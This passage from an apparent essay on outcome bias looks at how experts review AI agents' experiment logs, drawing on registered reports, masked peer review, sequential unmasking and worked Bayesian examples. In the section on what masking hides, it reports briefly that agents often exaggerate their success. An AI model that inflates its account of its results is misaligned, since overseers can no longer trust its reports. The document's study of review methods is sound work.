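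A 1977 experiment by Mahoney, described by Button and colleagues, came closer to measuring this. Mahoney randomly assigned referees to five versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and methods. One version stopped after the methods, and the others had positive, negative or mixed results. Referees rated the positive version nearly twice as highly as the negative one, even for its methods. Comparing both with the methods-only version would show whether good results raise ratings or bad ones lower them, but Button and colleagues give figures only for the positive and negative versions.

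### Registered reports

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews before the authors have collected any data. If the reviewers approve the question and the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer it. A journal can also withhold the results of a finished study from reviewers, as *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) points out.

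Reviewing the plan first is safer than masking a finished study because there is no outcome yet to leak. Developers could do the same by asking an expert to rate an agent's decision while the experiment is still running. The invented agent's tuning took up to 20 GPU-hours, so there would have been time. But somebody would have to notice important decisions as they arose, and most reviews begin only after a run has ended.

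Registered reports contain far more null results than standard papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard psychology papers. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, 56% of the main results in the registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in the standard papers.

Reviewers' outcome bias probably accounts for little of this difference. If 56% of the papers submitted to journals had negative results, and journals accepted positive and null papers at the rates reviewers recommended in the trial with the fabricated manuscript, 51% of published papers would still be negative. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as authors leaving null results unpublished, reanalyzing their data until they find something, or choosing riskier hypotheses for registered reports. Button and colleagues cite a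 survey in which 15 of 26 researchers who hadn't written up null findings said such findings had little chance of publication.

Registered reports also seem to be of higher quality. In a study by Soderberg and colleagues, summarized in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigor of their methods and analysis, and no lower on any of 19 criteria. The Center for Open Science's notice *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational, so careful researchers may have been more likely to choose the format. Nosek (2022) proposed a randomized trial that could settle this in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*.

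### Remedies that leave the outcome visible

Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome is much easier than hiding it, but it barely helped Fischhoff's students. Three added sentences of this kind only partly corrected the lessons that language models wrote after chance failures. Button and colleagues argue that when journal guidelines tell reviewers to judge only a study's rigor, reviewers will still find the methods less rigorous if the result is null. Mahoney's experiment supports this argument, although it didn't test any guidelines.

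*Position* suggests adding a short section on negative results to reviewers' instructions and letting authors protest if they think such results counted too heavily against them. An agent's developers could make similar complaints about a log review. This would help correct overly harsh ratings, but developers have no reason to complain when a lucky success makes a reviewer too lenient.

There is better evidence for asking people to consider how a result could have turned out differently, which reduced hindsight bias in Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments. But this mainly corrects a reviewer's estimate of the odds, so a reviewer who already knows the odds may still judge the agent's decision more harshly because it failed. She would also have to consider other outcomes for successful runs, where she is less likely to feel the need.

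Hospitals face the same problem when doctors review each other's cases. Credentialing Resource Center's *Reduce outcome bias through focused reviewer questions* advises the person who screens cases to give the reviewer specific questions about the care. One example is whether a doctor should have adjusted a patient's potassium level immediately instead of four hours later. The article reports no test of this advice. Although the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' experiment wrote almost entirely about the diagnostic process, the outcome still lowered their scores by a point.

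Specific questions can also introduce bias, because the person who writes them has often seen the outcome. "Should the agent have calculated how large an effect its test could detect?" is a fair question, but a reviewer who reads it can infer that someone thinks the agent missed a check. If screeners ask it only about failed runs, those runs will seem to have more faults. It would be better to write the questions before any run ends and use the same list for every log, so that reviewers look for the same faults in successful and failed runs. The list might not change how severely they judge the faults they find.

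### How a masked log reveals the outcome

A manuscript usually has a separate results section, and authors who know that reviewers won't see it can keep results out of the rest. Cambridge University Press (2019) describes a journal that accepts papers for masked review even if the authors have already analyzed their data, as long as the first submission doesn't refer to the results. An agent doesn't write its log under such a rule, and results appear throughout because the agent reads each one before deciding what to do next.

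In this respect, a log is more like a case study than a report of an experiment. Before the pilot, its guest editors wrote on Social Science Space that medical case records could "almost certainly never" be made blind. The pilot attracted no case studies. Findley and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that researchers can't describe this kind of work without referring to the data that shaped it.

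Deleting the final training time from the invented log would still leave many clues to the outcome. After a success, the agent would probably repeat the best run and start writing its report. After a failure, it might keep trying more ranges of learning rates until the budget ran out, which would make the log longer. Its notes might also mention flat numbers in hour five or have a less positive tone.

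Removing clues to the outcome also removes other information. Without the agent's notes, the reviewer can no longer follow its reasoning, and cutting both logs to the same length removes some of the work. She can also infer from a blacked-out passage that something there would have revealed the outcome. She might also have heard about the project elsewhere. Findley and colleagues required anyone submitting a finished study to document that its results weren't available anywhere a reviewer could find them, and the organizers of a log review would need a similar rule.

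### Asking reviewers to guess

The organizers can check how well masking worked by asking each reviewer, after she has rated the decision, how likely it is that the run succeeded. They can score the answers by average squared error, as Kanke scored agents' forecasts. If half the runs succeeded, a reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who always knows the outcome scores 0.

Reviewers can score below 0.25 even when the masking works, because a good plan is a legitimate reason to expect success. The organizers therefore need a second group that reads each log only up to the decision point. If the reviewers with masked logs guess the outcome better than this group, the later steps revealed information about it.

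The check is simpler with the two versions of the invented log because they are identical up to the choice. Suppose reviewers of the masked logs put the chance of success at 65% on average for the successful run and 35% for the failed one. That 30-point difference can only come from the later steps. For reviewers who had been told the outcomes, the difference would be 100 points. If ratings change in proportion to what reviewers believe about the outcome, about 30% of the outcome's effect remains after masking. A two-point gap between ratings of the successful and failed runs would have shrunk to about 0.6 points.

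The proportional rule is only an assumption, and a strong suspicion might affect reviewers almost as much as certainty. Wrong guesses can also affect ratings, because a reviewer who wrongly suspects that a run failed may mark down its decisions.

### What the reviewer no longer sees

Suppose the tuning had apparently cut training time by 90% instead of 10%. An experienced reviewer would suspect a mistake, such as a timer that stopped too early, and check timing code she might otherwise have skimmed. If every learning rate gave exactly the same training curve, the agent's setting probably never took effect. In both cases, masking the outcome would hide what may be the only sign of a bug.

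Findley and colleagues discuss a 2014 study of whether canvassing increased support for gay marriage, which the journal retracted over alleged fraud. They wonder whether reviewers who hadn't seen the results would have examined the data collection more closely and discovered the problem, and answer "perhaps". But hiding the results would also have hidden a warning sign, because the reported effect was, by their account, far larger and more lasting than nearly all earlier research on persuasion would suggest.

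Bugs of this kind are mostly errors in the agent's execution, so masking does less harm to ratings of its decisions, such as the choice to drop the hypothesis about sorted texts.

Masking also prevents the reviewer from judging how the agent responded to the result. She can't tell whether it repeated a surprising run, gave up too early or exaggerated its success. Shi and colleagues found that agents often exaggerate, and the reviewer needs to see the result to check their claims.

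For a log with many decision points, the reviewer would need a different version of the log for each decision, because the result of one experiment is also evidence for the next choice. Hiding that result keeps it from biasing the rating of the first decision, but the reviewer can't rate the second fairly without it.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Hiding the outcome would lose little if experts could judge a research decision equally well without it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared ratings of research ideas before and after other researchers had carried them out. It used 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 generated by an AI system. Experts had rated all of them as written proposals in an earlier study.

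Si and colleagues randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. A separately recruited panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
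| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on all four measures. Whether this was bias or learning depends on the measure.

The fall in effectiveness scores is the easiest to explain, because the first panel had to predict whether a method would work, while the second was told to look at the experiments' results. The lower scores show that the predictions for the AI ideas were too optimistic, but not that trying those ideas was a bad decision.

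The fall in novelty scores looks more like outcome bias, because a method's originality doesn't depend on whether it works. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of every aspect of an idea. But the second panel had also read a full paper and seen the code, which may have helped them recognize a familiar method.

The reviewers' comments suggest that they did learn something from the finished papers. They pointed out missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which the first panel had almost entirely overlooked. These can be real weaknesses, and some were probably hard to notice in a proposal. But poor results may also have made the reviewers search harder for faults, as a null result seems to have done in the trial with planted errors.

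A third panel could separate these explanations by rating the finished papers with the results removed. If it also gave the AI ideas low scores for novelty, the extra detail would explain the drop. If its scores were close to the first panel's, the results would be the more likely cause.

Some of the criticism was about how the ideas were carried out. Six of the AI ideas proposed human evaluation of the output, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic evaluation instead. One reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation, which was a fair comment on the paper but not on the idea. Si and colleagues found that leaving out these six ideas did not change their conclusions.

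The ratings of the proposals weren't neutral either. One reviewer wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". A reviewer of a masked log might also assume a good result and rate the decision too highly. To prevent this, she could state how likely and how valuable she thinks each result would be before rating the decision.

An idea's overall score before the experiments barely predicted its score afterwards, with a correlation of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, and differences between the two panels would have weakened any real relationship. So would luck, since even a perfect judge of decisions can't predict results that depend mostly on chance. Still, the result is a warning that ratings free of outcome bias may not be very accurate.

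### Rate, record, reveal, rate again

A reviewer can have the benefits of both masking and seeing the outcome if she rates the decision first and learns the outcome later. Forensic scientists call a similar procedure sequential unmasking. A DNA analyst interprets a crime scene sample and records her conclusions before she sees the suspect's profile, so that the profile can't influence how she reads an unclear sample. She may revise her conclusions afterwards, but the first version stays on file.

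Soderberg and colleagues used a similar order in their comparison of registered reports with standard papers. Their reviewers rated eight of the 19 criteria before they knew a paper's findings, seven after learning them, and four after finishing the paper. They rated each criterion only once, so the comparison doesn't show how learning the findings changed a rating.

A reviewer of the invented log could work in three stages. In the first, she would read the log up to the choice, rate the decision to drop the hypothesis, and write down how likely each option was to bring a gain. In the second, she would read the tuning steps with the final result hidden, rate the execution, and guess the outcome. In the third, she would see the result and the agent's report, and rate everything again.

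The organizers would keep both sets of ratings, and she would have to justify every change with something in the log other than the fact that the tuning failed. If a strange result led her to find a broken timer, she could lower her rating of the execution but not of the decision. If the failure made her notice that the agent had never calculated what its small test could detect, she could lower her rating of the decision, because the agent could have done that calculation in time.

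This requirement wouldn't remove all bias, since she would still look for faults more often after a failure than after a success. But anyone who read the review could see which criticisms she had made before learning the outcome. The journal that Cambridge University Press describes similarly adds a note on which part of a paper it accepted before seeing the results.

The reviewer could read a log with many decision points in chronological order and rate each decision before reading on. Each result would then be hidden while she rated the decision that led to it and visible when she rated the next one. This avoids the need for several masked copies, but it takes longer because she can't skip ahead to find out which decisions mattered. Her opinion of an early choice may also influence her ratings of later ones.

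The change between a reviewer's ratings before and after she learns the outcome is a poor measure of her outcome bias. After rating a decision 6 out of 10, she may want to appear consistent and repeat the rating, as many participants did in Baron and Hershey's first experiment. That would protect her second rating from bias, but it could also prevent a change that the outcome justified.

### Revealing the outcome to half the reviewers

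An organization could measure outcome bias among its own reviewers by telling only some of them how a run ended. Suppose 80 experts read the invented log up to the agent's decision. Each rates out of ten how likely the decision is to be sound, so that 6 means 60%, and estimates how often sound and unsound decisions of this kind succeed. The organizers then tell 40 of the experts, picked at random, that the tuning brought no gain. The other 40 learn nothing new, and all 80 rate the decision again.

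The average first rating is 6.0 in both groups. The average second rating is still 6.0 among the experts who weren't told the outcome, but 4.2 among those who were.

Part of that gap is warranted. If the experts estimate that sound decisions succeed half the time and unsound ones 30% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.52 after a failure. That justifies a drop of 0.8 points. (The difference of about two points in the earlier example with the same figures was between a success and a failure, whereas this is the difference between a failure and no information.) The remaining 1.0 point is outcome bias:

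$$\text{outcome bias} = (6.0 - 4.2) - 0.8 = 1.0.$$

The organizers should calculate the warranted drop for each expert separately, because an average can hide disagreement. If half of the experts had started at 9 and half at 3, the average would still have been 6.0, but the failure would have justified an average drop of only 0.5 points, because it should change a confident expert's mind less.

The result depends on the estimated success rates. If unsound decisions succeeded only 10% of the time, the failure would be stronger evidence and would justify a drop of about 1.5 points, leaving only 0.3 points of bias. If sound and unsound decisions succeeded equally often, all 1.8 points would be bias. Collecting the estimates before anyone learns the outcome at least keeps the failure from influencing them.

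Chance differences between the two groups can also obscure a bias. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the margin of error on the gap would be about 0.9 points, so a bias of 1.0 would be barely distinguishable from none. Adjusting for each expert's first rating would reduce the margin to about 0.5 points if first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.8.

The experts in the informed group should learn only that the tuning failed. If they also read the rest of the log, they might find a real flaw in the agent's reasoning, and the calculation wouldn't account for that.

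The organizers would need to repeat the test with the successful ending, because reviewers may be too lenient after successes but not too harsh after failures, or the reverse. With the same estimates, a success would justify raising the rating by 1.1 points. If the informed experts raised it by 1.4, the bias after successes would be 0.3 points, much less than after failures.

The first ratings make the measurement more precise, but they may also reduce the bias being measured, because experts want their later ratings to be consistent with their first ones. The organizers could check this by having some experts in each group skip the first rating. If the gap between informed and uninformed experts were larger among those who skipped it, writing down a rating before seeing the outcome would partly remedy the bias.
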